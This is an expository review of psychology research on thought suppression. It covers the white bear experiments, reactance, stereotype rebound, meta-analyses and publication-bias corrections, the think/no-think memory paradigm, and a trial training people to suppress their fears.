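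### Giving people permission to fail

When Wegner and colleagues rejected reactance, they assumed that commands restrict people as much as bans do. Wallaert and colleagues tested this assumption with candy. Students told not to eat it rated the restriction on their freedom at 6.81 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.80 for students given no instructions. Students told to eat it felt no more restricted than those given no instructions.

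However, the two groups answered different questions. The students who couldn't eat the candy rated their freedom to eat it, while those who had to eat it rated their freedom to eat other food. An order to eat candy mainly takes away the freedom not to eat it, which neither group rated. Bans may well provoke more resentment than commands, but this comparison was biased towards that result.

In the main experiment, 108 students spent five minutes writing down their thoughts and ticking a column each time they thought of a white bear. Half had the standard instruction to try not to think of one. The other half had the same instruction followed by "but of course if you need to, feel free". Within each half, some students had to remember a one-digit number and others a nine-digit number.

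The wording made little difference when students had one digit to remember. Those under the standard instruction, a plain ban, ticked the column 3.19 times on average, and those with permission to fail ticked it 2.77 times. With nine digits, the averages were 6.00 and 3.19. The longer number nearly doubled failures under the plain ban but had no clear effect on students with permission to fail.

Reactance alone doesn't explain why the load mattered. Wallaert and colleagues add a theory called *attentional myopia*, according to which people short of attention respond to the strongest pressure and neglect the rest. A plain ban creates a strong urge to defy it, so a busy person thinks of the bear. Permission weakens the urge and leaves the person enough attention to think about something else. In a separate group of 171 students, those with permission did report that the bear took up less of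 their attention.

They regard the result as hard for ironic process theory to explain, but it may be easier than they suggest. If a thought of the bear no longer counts as much of a failure, a monitoring process should search for it less and prime it less. In the invented example of the dieter, removing the boost from monitoring reduces his forbidden thoughts by only 0.2 a minute when his attention is free, but by 0.8 when he is under load. Wallaert and colleagues found the same pattern, with a small difference without a load and a large one with it.

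Permission may also have made people try less. Wallaert and colleagues checked this by asking other students how hard they had tried. Reported effort barely differed in a sample of 40, but in a sample of 339, which deserves more trust, students with permission reported less effort (4.53 against 5.23 on a nine-point scale). Wallaert and colleagues explain that suppression had become easier and so needed less effort. Students with permission may equally have cared less about the goal and so monitored their thoughts less.

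The experiment is good evidence that motivation affects how well people suppress thoughts under load, and it gives reactance more support than it had in 1987. It doesn't show that reactance replaces the monitoring process. It also doesn't show that a plain ban is worse than no ban, because no group was thinking freely, and it doesn't test rebound, because the counting stopped when people stopped suppressing the thought.

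If the reactance account is correct, success at suppressing a thought should depend heavily on who imposes the ban. Wallaert and colleagues predict that people who choose to suppress a thought for their own reasons will feel little reactance and should fail less. A dieter trying not to think about cake would then do better under his own rule than under the same rule from a friend. Ironic process theory gives no obvious reason to expect this, since he has to check for thoughts of cake in either case. An experiment that varied only the source of the ban would therefore separate the two theories better than one that softened its wording.

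### Stereotypes that come back

In *Out of mind but back in sight*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994) tested for rebound with stereotypes, which, unlike white bears, many people have their own reasons to avoid. In the first of three experiments, as Monteith and colleagues describe it, participants saw a photograph of a skinhead and spent five minutes writing about a typical day in his life. Some were told to avoid stereotypes. Then everyone wrote about a second skinhead, with no instructions about stereotypes. Raters judged that the people who had been told to avoid stereotypes wrote less stereotypical first passages than the others, but more stereotypical second passages.

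This design avoids several weaknesses of the white bear experiments. Both groups did the same two tasks in the same order, so they had equal practice and equal time to get bored. The comparison group had written what came naturally. Raters counted the stereotypes, so participants didn't have to ring a bell or even notice a stereotype. The stereotypes also came back in the second task even though nobody was told to think about the forbidden subject. However, raters can see only what people put on paper, and a person might have a stereotyped thought and leave it out.

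The other two experiments looked for the rebound in different ways. In one, participants wrote the first passage and then went into a room to meet the skinhead, who had supposedly stepped out and left his belongings on a chair. Those who had avoided stereotypes in writing sat further from the chair. In the other, participants who had avoided stereotypes were quicker to recognise words that fit the skinhead stereotype. The results from a timed task and two kinds of ordinary behaviour therefore agree, which has rarely happened in the white bear research. The seating result is the most open to other explanations, since someone might keep away from a stranger's things out of politeness, but politeness should have affected both groups.

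Thoughts can rebound even when no experimenter has forbidden them. In later experiments by Macrae, Bodenhausen and Milne, participants who had been made more self-aware wrote less stereotypical passages about a male hairdresser, apparently because self-awareness reminded them of their own standards. When the self-awareness faded, they wrote highly stereotypical ones. Since nobody had forbidden anything, neither the words of a ban nor resentment towards an experimenter can explain the change.

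Rebound doesn't appear with every stereotyped group, though. *Anxiety-Induced Response Perseverance and Stereotyping Change* (Hall and Crisp, 2003) describes work by Wyer, Sherman and Stroessner in which stereotypes rebounded when participants didn't know the target person's race, but not when they did. The rebound returned when participants who knew the person's race were also kept busy with a second task. The likely explanation is that people feel free to stereotype skinheads once the instruction to suppress ends, but go on suppressing racial stereotypes because of their own standards or fear of disapproval.

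Hall and Crisp tested anxiety as the load. They had 54 students write about a Chinese person, half with instructions to avoid stereotypes, and then judge a Chinese woman from a short description. Some students made the judgement while expecting to give a filmed speech. Among the calmer students, stereotyping rose by 3.51 points after suppression and by 2.00 points without it. This difference was in the direction of rebound but could have been due to chance. Among the anxious students, stereotyping rose by only 0.88 points after suppression and by 2.90 without it, although Hall and Crisp had expected the effects of anxiety and suppression to add up. The four groups had only 12 to 15 students each. Raters also saw no difference between the first passages of students told to avoid stereotypes and those of the other students, so it isn't clear that anyone had suppressed stereotypes.

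## Pooled results and failed replications

An experiment with groups as small as Hall and Crisp's can easily miss a real effect or show a false one by chance. A *meta-analysis* reduces this problem by converting the results of many experiments to a common scale and averaging them. Psychologists have done this at least three times for thought suppression.

Opinions about the evidence already differed by 2001. In 2000, a review in *Clinical Psychology Review*, *Paradoxical and less paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, called the laboratory findings "highly consistent". A year later, the same journal published a meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street with the same main title as Wegner's 1987 paper. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* described the laboratory results as mixed.

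### What the three meta-analyses included

Abramowitz and colleagues found a small to moderate rebound, whose size depended on what people were suppressing and how the experimenters measured the rebound. People with a clinical diagnosis didn't show a larger rebound than others, but only 8 of the 28 studies included patients, according to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*.

Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012), in *Psychopathology and thought suppression*, found no overall difference in the ability to suppress thoughts between people with psychological disorders, or symptoms of them, and people without. People with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder had slightly fewer returning thoughts during suppression than people without those symptoms.

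Both meta-analyses found that people think of the target less while suppressing it, which seems to count against immediate enhancement. Wang and colleagues objected that neither gave separate results for suppression under load, the condition in which Wegner expected it to backfire. They searched for experiments and dissertations up to December 2018, read 170 in full and kept 31.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Comparison condition | During suppression | Afterwards |
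|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramowitz and colleagues | 28 controlled studies, 8 with patients | Concentrating on the target | Fewer target thoughts | Small to moderate rebound |
| Magee and colleagues | Studies of people with and without disorders or symptoms | Concentrating on the target | Fewer target thoughts | Rebound |
| Wang and colleagues | 31 studies, 83 effects | Concentrating on the target | Fewer without a load, more with one | Small rebound, not significant after correction |

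This report takes its descriptions of the comparison conditions in the two older meta-analyses from Wang and colleagues. In their meta-analysis, some studies compared people with their own earlier performance rather than with a separate group.

Each of the 31 studies had to include a concentration condition. The skinhead experiments by Macrae and colleagues aren't among them, presumably because their comparison groups wrote what came naturally. Those experiments had a better design than the white bear experiments, so the average leaves out some of the best evidence for rebound. It also doesn't show whether suppressing thoughts of cake is worse for a dieter than leaving them alone.

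Another eight studies qualified but didn't report enough data. One was a 1998 dissertation called *Nonreplicating white bears and other irrepressible cautions*. The others included Wegner's mood experiments and a paper by Förster and Liberman on motivational inference, so the omissions don't all favour one side.

### How large the effects are

Meta-analysts often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. If the men at the bus stop averaged 10 thoughts of cake in five minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, a rebound of *d* = 0.19 would mean about one extra thought.

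Another way to understand *d* is to pick one suppressor and one comparison subject at random and ask how often the suppressor has more target thoughts. If thoughts in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance is

Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With no effect, the answer is 50 percent. The last column of this table applies the formula to Wang and colleagues' averages. The 95% interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data.

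| Period | Effects | People | *d* | 95% interval | Suppressor has more target thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 | 16% |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 | 60% |
| Afterwards, all studies | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 | 55% |
| Afterwards, no load earlier | 38 | 1,555 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 55% |
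| Afterwards, load earlier | 3 | 81 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 | 52% |

By far the largest effect is that people suppress a thought successfully when nothing else demands their attention. The comparison subjects were trying to think of the target, which makes this success look more impressive than it is.

The average rebound effect is small. If one person who suppressed a thought and one person from the comparison group are picked at random, the chance that the suppressor later has the thought more often is estimated at between 51 percent, which nobody would notice, and 60 percent. The 1987 experiment that made rebound famous found an effect three times the later average (*d* = 0.57, or about 66 percent).

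Wang and colleagues conclude that rebound occurs whether or not people were under load while suppressing. However, their estimate for rebound after a load rests on only three effects, with an interval from 30 to 74 percent, and they warn that it isn't reliable. These data can't show whether load doubles the rebound or abolishes it.

It is also unclear how long rebound lasts. After suppression ends, experimenters have generally looked for rebound only for a period as long as the suppression itself, and Wang and colleagues know of no evidence about what happens after the first ten minutes.

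### Load, or the way of measuring?

The load may not fully explain the difference between suppressing with and without one (−1.38 against 0.34), because the studies with a load also tended to measure thoughts differently. Wang and colleagues noticed that the experiments showing immediate enhancement under load used mostly indirect measures, such as timed colour naming, while the one that failed to show it asked people to report their thoughts. In their list of individual effects, the results closely follow the type of measure.

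| Measure | Load | Effects during suppression | Effects showing more target thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | No | 34 | 4 |
| Self-report | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect | No | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect | Yes | 5 | 5 |

All six effects from indirect measures show more target thoughts among suppressors, including the one without cognitive load. Both self-report effects under load show fewer target thoughts. How an experiment measured thoughts predicts the direction of its result about as well as whether it used a load.

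Cognitive load probably matters. When Wegner and Erber varied it and kept the measure the same, suppressors did worse than concentrators only under load. But that evidence comes from two small experiments, and the pooled result adds less to it than the gap of 1.73 between the averages suggests. Wang and colleagues suggest that people under-report forbidden thoughts to look obedient, which would hide immediate enhancement from self-reports. Another possible explanation, if Wegner and Smart are right about deep activation, is that the thought becomes more accessible without becoming conscious more often.

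In one self-report study, Trinder and Salkovskis had people suppress personal intrusive thoughts for four days outside the laboratory, with no added load. It found the largest immediate enhancement on the list (*d* = 1.67). The study had only 32 participants, but it ran for days, while most of the other experiments lasted ten minutes or less. Everyday life may also have provided plenty of load.

### The experiments that may be missing

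Small experiments give erratic results. Suppose suppression has no after-effect and a hundred laboratories each test 20 people. Some will find a large rebound by chance, and about as many will find a large effect in the opposite direction. With 20 people, the effect size *d* must reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.4 for 100 people. If journals prefer significant results that fit the theory, a form of *publication bias*, the small studies they publish will mostly show large rebounds, and the published average will be too high.

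Researchers can't count unpublished experiments directly, but they can look for signs that some are missing. They plot each study's *d* against its *standard error*, which measures imprecision and shrinks as the sample grows. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with large studies close together and small ones scattered evenly on both sides. If small studies with unwelcome results are missing, one side is thin, and the smaller studies show larger effects on average. Statisticians call this pattern *small-study bias* because it can have causes other than selective publication.

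To correct for it, Wang and colleagues fitted two equations to the studies, where *SE* is the standard error:

*d* = *a* + *b* × *SE* (called PET)

*d* = *a* + *b* × *SE*² (called PEESE)

In both, *a* is the effect the equation predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. Suppose small studies with a standard error of 0.4 average *d* = 0.6, and larger ones with a standard error of 0.2 average 0.3. PET fits a straight line through these points and gives an effect of 0. PEESE fits a curve that flattens out as studies get larger, and gives 0.2. The usual rule is to use PEESE if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero, and PET otherwise.

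For rebound, the PEESE estimate was −0.07, which isn't significantly different from zero. The PET estimate was −0.18, which is significant and would mean that people think of the target slightly *less* after suppressing it. Suppression without a cognitive load still worked after the correction, though the effect shrank from −1.38 to −0.53.

Wang and colleagues reply that the correction is unreliable when studies vary widely, as these do. They estimate that 72 percent of the variation between rebound results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Even within one paper, by Roemer and Borkovec, three groups of 30 people had rebounds of −0.35, 0.68 and 0.86. Wang and colleagues add that such tests make statistical predictions and can't confirm that any study is missing.

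Their own results show how far off the correction can be. The three rebound effects after a load were 0.80, −0.27 and −0.47. PEESE adjusted their average from 0.08 to 1.92, and PET adjusted it to 3.53, both far higher than any observed effect. The largest of the three studies happened to have the largest effect, so the equations predicted a still larger one for a perfect study.

Another reason to doubt the correction is the design of the largest studies, which it treats as the most accurate. The four largest rebound samples, of 144, 134, 109 and 87 people, all gave slightly negative results, but the three largest, all from Rutledge's research group, had no separate comparison group. Participants thought about the target, suppressed it, and then thought about it again, and the experimenters compared the last period with the first. Participants may have been bored with the target by the last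 period, which would hide a rebound. Part of the apparent small-study bias could therefore come from a difference in design.

These are good reasons not to conclude that rebound is zero, but they don't support the figure of 0.19. Because that average allows for real differences between studies, it gives small ones a fair amount of weight. When Wang and colleagues took the studies without a cognitive load and weighted them almost entirely by precision, rebound fell to 0.03, even before any correction for bias. Whether people rebound on average seems to depend heavily on which experiments one trusts.

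### Results in the wrong direction

Niczyporuk argues that rebound hasn't been convincingly shown. She points out that people who had suppressed the target later thought of it less than the comparison subjects did in 18 percent of the cases that Abramowitz and colleagues analysed, and in 19 of the 41 cases (46 percent) in Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis. If suppression had no after-effect, about half of the results should be reversed in this way.

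The 46 percent is worrying, but less so than it sounds, because half of these samples had 30 people or fewer. With 15 people in each of two groups, a real rebound of 0.19 would come out reversed by chance about 30 percent of the time, and more often if the true effect differs between studies. The number of reversals is therefore fairly consistent with no rebound, but also with a small rebound that appears only under some conditions.

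The type of measure also seems to matter. In the same list of effects, 18 of the 37 self-report results show a rebound and 19 show the reverse, about what chance would produce. All four results from indirect measures show a rebound, with *d* between 0.60 and 0.94. Four results are too few to be conclusive, and publication bias could affect them too, but they suggest that a better experiment should include both kinds of measure. Niczyporuk agrees that indirect measures typically show paradoxical effects, but notes that they don't consistently match people's reports, so it isn't clear what they measure.

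Some experiments failed to find rebound with the white bear. In *Suppression of Negative and Neutral Thoughts*, people thought of white bears less often as the experiment went on. Other people first suppressed a negative thought that had recently been troubling them, and that thought became nearly three times as frequent. Thoughts that matter to the person don't always rebound, however. Rutledge had 109 people suppress unpleasant intrusive thoughts of their own, and they showed a slight reversal of the effect.

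A student thesis from the University of Groningen, *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect*, describes a more recent attempt with 61 psychology students. The manipulation checks, which test whether the instructions changed what people did, showed no significant effects, so the students may not have suppressed anything. The study is therefore at most weak evidence against rebound.

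Most of these experiments were too small to confirm or refute an effect of the size Wang and colleagues report. An experimenter comparing two groups would need about 435 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rebound of 0.19. With 17 in each, as in 1987, the chance is below 10 percent, so if the true effect is 0.19, Wegner's group was lucky to find it. A replication with a few dozen people would probably fail even if rebound is real.

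The obvious remedy is a large *preregistered* experiment, ideally run by several laboratories. Researchers would publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Wang and colleagues called for this in 2020. No preregistered or multi-site replication of the white bear task seems to have appeared by late 2026, although a small one would be easy to miss.

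A preregistered replication might well change the evidence for ironic rebound. One has been done for a different task, in which people try to stop a learned word from coming to mind and later have trouble remembering it. Most earlier studies had found this effect, but *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues, 2023) found almost none in 150 people (*d* = 0.03).

### What "try not to think" asks people to do

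A larger experiment would help little if the white bear task doesn't measure what it is supposed to. In the encyclopedia article *Thought Suppression*, the psychologist Christine Purdon (2020) writes that the results are "highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental artifact".

One of Niczyporuk's concerns, drawn from Purdon's work, is that it is unclear whether picturing a detail such as the bear's teeth, or briefly remembering the instruction, counts as thinking about a white bear. Two people with identical thoughts could easily ring the bell a different number of times. This makes the counts noisier, but noise alone shouldn't create a rebound, since both groups face the same uncertainty. The problem is more serious if suppression changes how people count. Someone who has spent five minutes watching for any trace of a bear may go on ringing for faint traces that others would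 ignore.

Purdon also asks about people's history with the thought and how much they want to be rid of it. Hardly any participants have struggled with thoughts of white bears before, and failing to suppress them has no consequences. Wang and colleagues similarly note that people usually decide for themselves to suppress a thought in ordinary life, but follow someone else's instructions in experiments. The resentment that Wallaert and colleagues studied could therefore make immediate enhancement look larger than it is outside the laboratory.

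Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, point out that the 1987 instruction, "Try not to think of a white bear", doesn't tell people how. One person might briefly block out all thoughts, while another pictures a pink elephant, repeats a tune or daydreams about dinner. These methods take different amounts of effort and may not work equally well. The experimenters also didn't check whether people kept trying for the full five minutes. The average may combine strategies that backfire with others that don't, which could be one reason the results vary so much.

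The instruction also told people to ring the bell "every time" the bear came to mind. Mamat and colleagues think this wording implies that the bear surely will come to mind, so people may expect to fail. That expectation might increase thoughts of the bear during suppression, but it explains rebound less well, because the comparison group in 1987 also had to ring the bell every time.

Under cognitive load, someone who has to suppress a word while listening and responding to other words keeps switching between tasks. Mamat and colleagues' most interesting objection is that each switch interrupts the suppression, which people then find harder to resume because the mind inhibits a task when it moves on to another. The thought might return because people keep having to stop and restart the suppression, without a monitoring process priming it.

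This could explain why suppression works less well under load. It doesn't so easily explain why suppressors would think of the target more than people concentrating on it. Switching should interrupt concentration too, making the two groups more alike without either overtaking the other. To explain the reversal, Mamat and colleagues also need their point that switching tasks improves memory for irrelevant material and impairs memory for relevant material. "House" is irrelevant for a suppressor and relevant for someone concentrating on it.

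If they are right, a load that doesn't make people switch tasks shouldn't cause immediate enhancement. Among the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, the closest to a test is an experiment by Cioffi and Holloway, in which the load was enduring pain. It produced the largest immediate enhancement of the seven effects under load, at *d* = 0.81. But pain was also what people were trying not to think about, and pain is hard to ignore while it lasts.

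## Experiments on stopping a memory from coming to mind

In the white bear task, the only reminder of the forbidden thought is the instruction itself. In daily life, other things can bring a thought to mind, as the smell of a bakery can make a dieter think of cake. In 2001 the psychologists Michael Anderson and Collin Green published a task that does supply reminders. People see a reminder repeatedly and each time stop the memory that goes with it from coming to mind, which psychologists call *retrieval suppression*. Afterwards they usually find the memory slightly harder to recall, which is roughly the opposite of rebound.

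### The think/no-think task

The experimenter first teaches a volunteer a few dozen word pairs, such as *ordeal–roach*, until "ordeal" reliably brings "roach" to mind. In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026), people had to get at least 80 percent of 30 pairs right before going on, which took about seven rounds of testing on average.

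In the second phase the reminders appear alone, for three or four seconds each. If "ordeal" is green, the volunteer recalls "roach". If it is red, she keeps looking at "ordeal" and stops "roach" from coming to mind. Each reminder keeps its colour and typically comes up ten times or more. Some experimenters ask for *direct suppression*, which means blocking the word without replacing it. Others ask for *thought substitution*, which means thinking of a different word. The remaining pairs, called *baseline* pairs, don't appear in this phase.

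Finally, the volunteer takes a memory test that nobody has told her about. *Suppression-induced forgetting* is

baseline recall − recall of suppressed words.

The experiments need the baseline because recalling a word makes it easier to recall again. In the experiment by Wolsink and colleagues, people recalled 10 percentage points fewer red words than green ones, but 7 of those points came from practice with the green words and only 3 from suppressing the red ones.

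The experimenter can test "roach" in two ways. In a *same-probe* test, the volunteer sees "ordeal" again. If she can't answer, the link between the two words may have weakened, or a substitute word may be getting in the way. In an *independent-probe* test, she sees a new reminder, such as "insect – r". A weak link to "ordeal" shouldn't matter here, so if she still can't answer, "roach" itself has probably become harder to recall. Niczyporuk notes that people forgot suppressed words even when experimenters paid them for each one they recalled, so she doesn't seem to be just holding back a word she thinks she shouldn't say.

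### How reliable the forgetting is

*Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) pooled 500 effects from 120 studies. The average effect was between about *d* = 0.20 and 0.40.

| Test | What the volunteer sees | Average extra forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe | "ordeal – ?" | About 6% |
| Independent probe | "insect – r?" | 5–6% |
| Recognition | "roach", and whether she learned it | 2–4% |

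For someone who suppresses twelve words, 6 percent is less than one word. The effect isn't much larger than the average rebound of 0.19 in the white bear studies. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the think/no-think task compares different words in the same person. The evidence for forgetting is stronger mainly because there are many more studies, a smaller share of them fail to find the effect, and most of Clark and colleagues' tests showed no sign of publication bias.

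The smaller loss on recognition tests suggests that people still retain some of the words they can't recall. Thought substitution increased forgetting on same-probe tests and reduced it on independent-probe tests. This would make sense if a substitute interferes with the old reminder but has little effect on memory for the word itself. People also forgot more when they suppressed personal memories or worries than when they suppressed words or pictures, which is encouraging for using the method outside the laboratory. However, the results varied widely between studies.

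An earlier meta-analysis by Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), pooled 96 effects from 25 studies and analysed healthy people separately from people with a disorder or raised symptoms. Healthy people showed a forgetting effect of 0.28, which publication bias may have inflated. The other group showed no reliable forgetting overall. The estimate was 0.05 for more depressed people and −0.21 for more anxious people, who therefore remembered suppressed words slightly better than baseline words. That is the closest result to a rebound in this literature, but it is unclear from this result whether anxiety makes suppression harder or whether people who suppress badly become anxious.

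Some experiments have found no forgetting in healthy people either. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2001 result in three experiments and failed (*Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*). In 2020, Wessel, Zandstra, Heininga and colleagues noted that the literature contained few null results, and they reported previously unpublished replications. The preregistered replication with 150 people found almost no effect, but it took place online, where keeping people on task may have been harder.

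Wolsink and colleagues also preregistered their experiment, and tested 80 people in person. The 3-point difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = .04). A Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, found nearly equal support for both. People recalled 89 percent of the baseline words, so there was little forgetting to detect. The researchers also hoped that suppressed words would at least come to mind more slowly, but found no clear delay.

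Defenders of the task reply that it works only if people follow the instructions. A volunteer who expects a test might rehearse "roach" whenever "ordeal" appears in red. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues (2021), in *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, found more forgetting among people who reported following the instructions. Poor compliance might therefore explain some failures, but people who find suppression easy are also more likely to keep doing it. More than half of Wolsink's volunteers expected a test, but in Liu's sample that expectation was unrelated to forgetting.

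*Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* raises another doubt, that the forgetting may be a side effect of remembering other words. Volunteers spend half of the second phase recalling green words, and those well-practised words may interfere with recalling the red ones at the test. If so, an experiment with only red words should produce less forgetting.

*Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes a plan for a large replication that should help. It would run the task at several sites, with one version asking people to substitute another thought and another asking them to avoid the thought without a substitute. The researchers registered their protocol in 2023, and Kevin van Schie presented the project at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026. APS's summary of that session, *Forgetting By Design* (2026), states that memory suppression "can be observed" but depends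 on context. But the summary covers four lines of research, so it doesn't show what the replication found. No figures from the replication seem to have been published by early December 2026.

### Training people to suppress their fears

In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) used a version of the task on people's real worries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults from 16 countries and worked with each by video call. Each person listed 20 fears about the future, along with neutral events and hopes, and chose a reminder and a key detail for each. Someone afraid that a parent would fall ill might have chosen "hospital" as the reminder and "ventilator" as the detail.

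For three days, 61 people practised suppressing some of their fears, and 59 practised on neutral events instead. When a reminder appeared in red for four seconds, they recognised which event it referred to and then stopped themselves from imagining it for the remaining time. They did this 36 times for each event. In other trials they vividly imagined hopeful or neutral events.

Immediately afterwards, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of similar events they had listed but left out of the training. The suppressed events had also become less vivid and less upsetting. Mamat and Anderson also counted the people whose fears had grown since before the training, because an average can improve even when a few people get worse.

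| Change among the 61 who suppressed fears | Suppressed fears | Fears left alone |
|---|---|---|
| More vivid just after training | 6 people | 5 people |
| More upsetting just after training | 15 people | 15 people |
| More vivid three months later | 14 people | 21 people |

The first column of numbers is not clearly higher than the second, as it should be if suppression caused fears to rebound. After three months, though, suppressed fears and other fears no longer differed on average, so the forgetting had worn off. Both were still less vivid than before the training, so there was no rebound.

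The people who suppressed fears also improved more on a combined measure of mental health than those who suppressed neutral events, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p just under 0.05). Their risk of becoming more depressed was 57 percent lower. Three months later they were still less depressed than before the training, but the two groups no longer differed on the combined measure. The most anxious people gained the most, both immediately and at the follow-up. Around four in five participants said they had kept using suppression without being asked, so the lasting benefits may come more from practice during those three months than from the three days of training.

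In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), Luis Valero objects that 120 people across 16 countries and four groups are too few, and that nobody can check what people do while they are supposed to imagine nothing. Both criticisms are fair. He adds that telling someone not to imagine a hospital already makes them think of one. That is surely true for the first second of each trial, when the instructions required people to recognise the event. But if that initial thought made fears return afterwards, more people should have reported an increase in the fears they suppressed than in the ones they left alone.

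A more serious problem is that people rated their own mood and knew what they had practised. Those who had spent three days blocking out thoughts of their worst fears had more reason to expect to feel better than those who had blocked out thoughts of neutral events. In December 2025, Niczyporuk knew of no other experiment on how suppressing personally important thoughts affects mental health. No replication seems to have appeared since.

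### Whether suppressed words leak out

A suppressed memory might still influence people without their noticing. Wegner and Smart's idea of deep activation, that a suppressed thought stays ready to surface, implies that it should. Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019) tested this with word puzzles in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*. Their 30 volunteers learned pairs such as *nylon–tape*, then suppressed some of the second words ten times each in what they believed was a test of attention. Next they began a creativity test that seemed unrelated. In one puzzle, they had to find a word that goes with "measure", "worm" and "video" (the answer is "tape").

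People solved more puzzles when the answer was a baseline word than when it was a word they hadn't studied, which is ordinary priming. When the answer was a suppressed word, they did no better than with unstudied words. A second experiment found the same result, which also held among the 46 people across both experiments who hadn't noticed any connection between the tasks.

The experimenters told another 30 people that some answers came from the earlier word pairs and that they should try to remember them. These people solved as many puzzles with suppressed answers as with baseline answers. Wang, Luppi and colleagues explain that they had seen "nylon" ten times while suppressing "tape", so they easily remembered "nylon" and could use it as an extra clue. This suggests that suppression made "tape" less likely to come to mind spontaneously but didn't remove it from memory.

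In an earlier experiment, people suppressed the second word in pairs such as *straw–hat* and later said whatever "straw" brought to mind. They were less likely to say "hat" or other words that fit the same meaning of "straw". But this test reused "straw" as the reminder, so words that people had thought of earlier to avoid "hat" may have come to mind instead. The puzzles avoid that problem by using new reminders.

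These results look very different from Wegner and Erber's, but both could be correct. In Wegner and Erber's experiment, hurried people were especially likely to say "house" in response to "home" while they were still trying to suppress "house". The people solving puzzles had finished suppressing and thought they were doing something else. A word could therefore be more accessible while someone is trying to avoid it and less accessible afterwards.

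Some traces of a memory survive suppression. People who have recently read "analogy" find it harder to complete "A_L_ _GY" as "allergy", because the similar spelling misleads them. In an experiment that Wang, Luppi and colleagues cite, suppressing "analogy" didn't reduce this interference. Suppression may weaken access to a word's meaning but leave the memory of its spelling intact.

Suppressing a memory may also weaken other memories. When experimenters show people unrelated material during the second phase of the task, people later remember it less well if it appeared close in time to a suppression attempt. Niczyporuk's review calls this the *amnesic shadow*. If the same thing happens in everyday life, a dieter who stops himself from thinking about cake outside a bakery may later struggle to remember whom he met there. People probably stop the memory by briefly turning down the processes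 that store and retrieve memories in general, which also weakens their memory of whatever else is happening at the time.

Some researchers hope to use the shadow to help people forget unwanted material without having to confront it. They present the material too briefly for people to notice, shortly before or after people try to suppress something else. For most purposes, though, the shadow is a drawback, and it grows with the number of suppression attempts.

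### Why the two tasks give different results

| | White bear task | Think/no-think task |
|---|---|---|
| What people avoid | One thought | Usually a dozen or so words |
| How they know what to avoid | The instruction names it | A reminder appears, and they know what goes with it |
| How long they suppress it | Several minutes without a break | A few seconds at a time |
| What researchers count afterwards | Thoughts people report having | Words people can't recall |
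| Usual comparison | Other people, who think of the target or think freely | Other words that the same person learned and left alone |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because rebound studies measure how often a thought comes to mind, while forgetting studies test whether people can recall a memory when they try. Neither task makes volunteers forget what a white bear is, and a volunteer who forgot that "roach" was paired with "ordeal" could still think about cockroaches often.

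In the think/no-think task, researchers can ask people after each red reminder whether the word came to mind anyway, which is the closest equivalent to Wegner's bell. These intrusions become less frequent with repeated attempts. People who have more intrusions also tend to report more white bears during suppression, at least in the practice phase, so the two tasks probably draw on some of the same ability. Results from both tasks also suggest that healthy people can usually keep a thought out while they are trying. The results differ mainly in what happens later. Niczyporuk argues that researchers should establish whether rebound is real before trying to explain the difference, which seems right given how weak the evidence for rebound is.

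If rebound is real, the length of each attempt could matter. Someone avoiding white bears for five minutes has to keep checking for them, because a bear could come to mind at any time. In the think/no-think task, people start suppressing when a red word appears and stop when it disappears, so they have less need to keep watch. The forgetting could therefore be consistent with ironic process theory, because a monitoring process that runs for four seconds has little time to prime anything. Both kinds of suppression take effort. Niczyporuk cites studies in which a second task, tiredness or lack of sleep made people worse at suppressing memories too.

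The psychologists Anderson and Huddleston think the more important difference is that the white bear instruction names its target. According to their *goal-integration theory*, a person has to remember her goal in order to keep pursuing it. In the white bear task, her goal is to avoid thinking of white bears, so each time she reminds herself of it, she thinks of one. The think/no-think instruction is a rule about red words, which she can remember without thinking of roaches. Anderson and Huddleston conclude that the white bear task is a poor guide to suppression in general.

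Niczyporuk accepts that naming the target makes suppression harder but doesn't think it invalidates the white bear task. She argues that unwanted thoughts in ordinary life are often similar, since people usually know exactly what they don't want to think about. She also points out that people who aren't under mental load keep white bears out fairly well, even though the instruction names them. And when "roach" slips into someone's mind during a red trial, that person knows exactly which word to get rid of, yet these moments seem to help trigger the forgetting.

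The last point is weaker than the others. A volunteer who notices "roach" can push it away and return to a rule that doesn't mention it, while someone avoiding white bears has only a rule that does. Goal-integration theory explains why people think of the bear during suppression, but it doesn't by itself explain rebound, because people no longer need to remember the ban once it ends. The earlier reminders would also need to have a lasting effect. That is possible, since each reminder is a little like a green trial, which makes a word easier to recall later.

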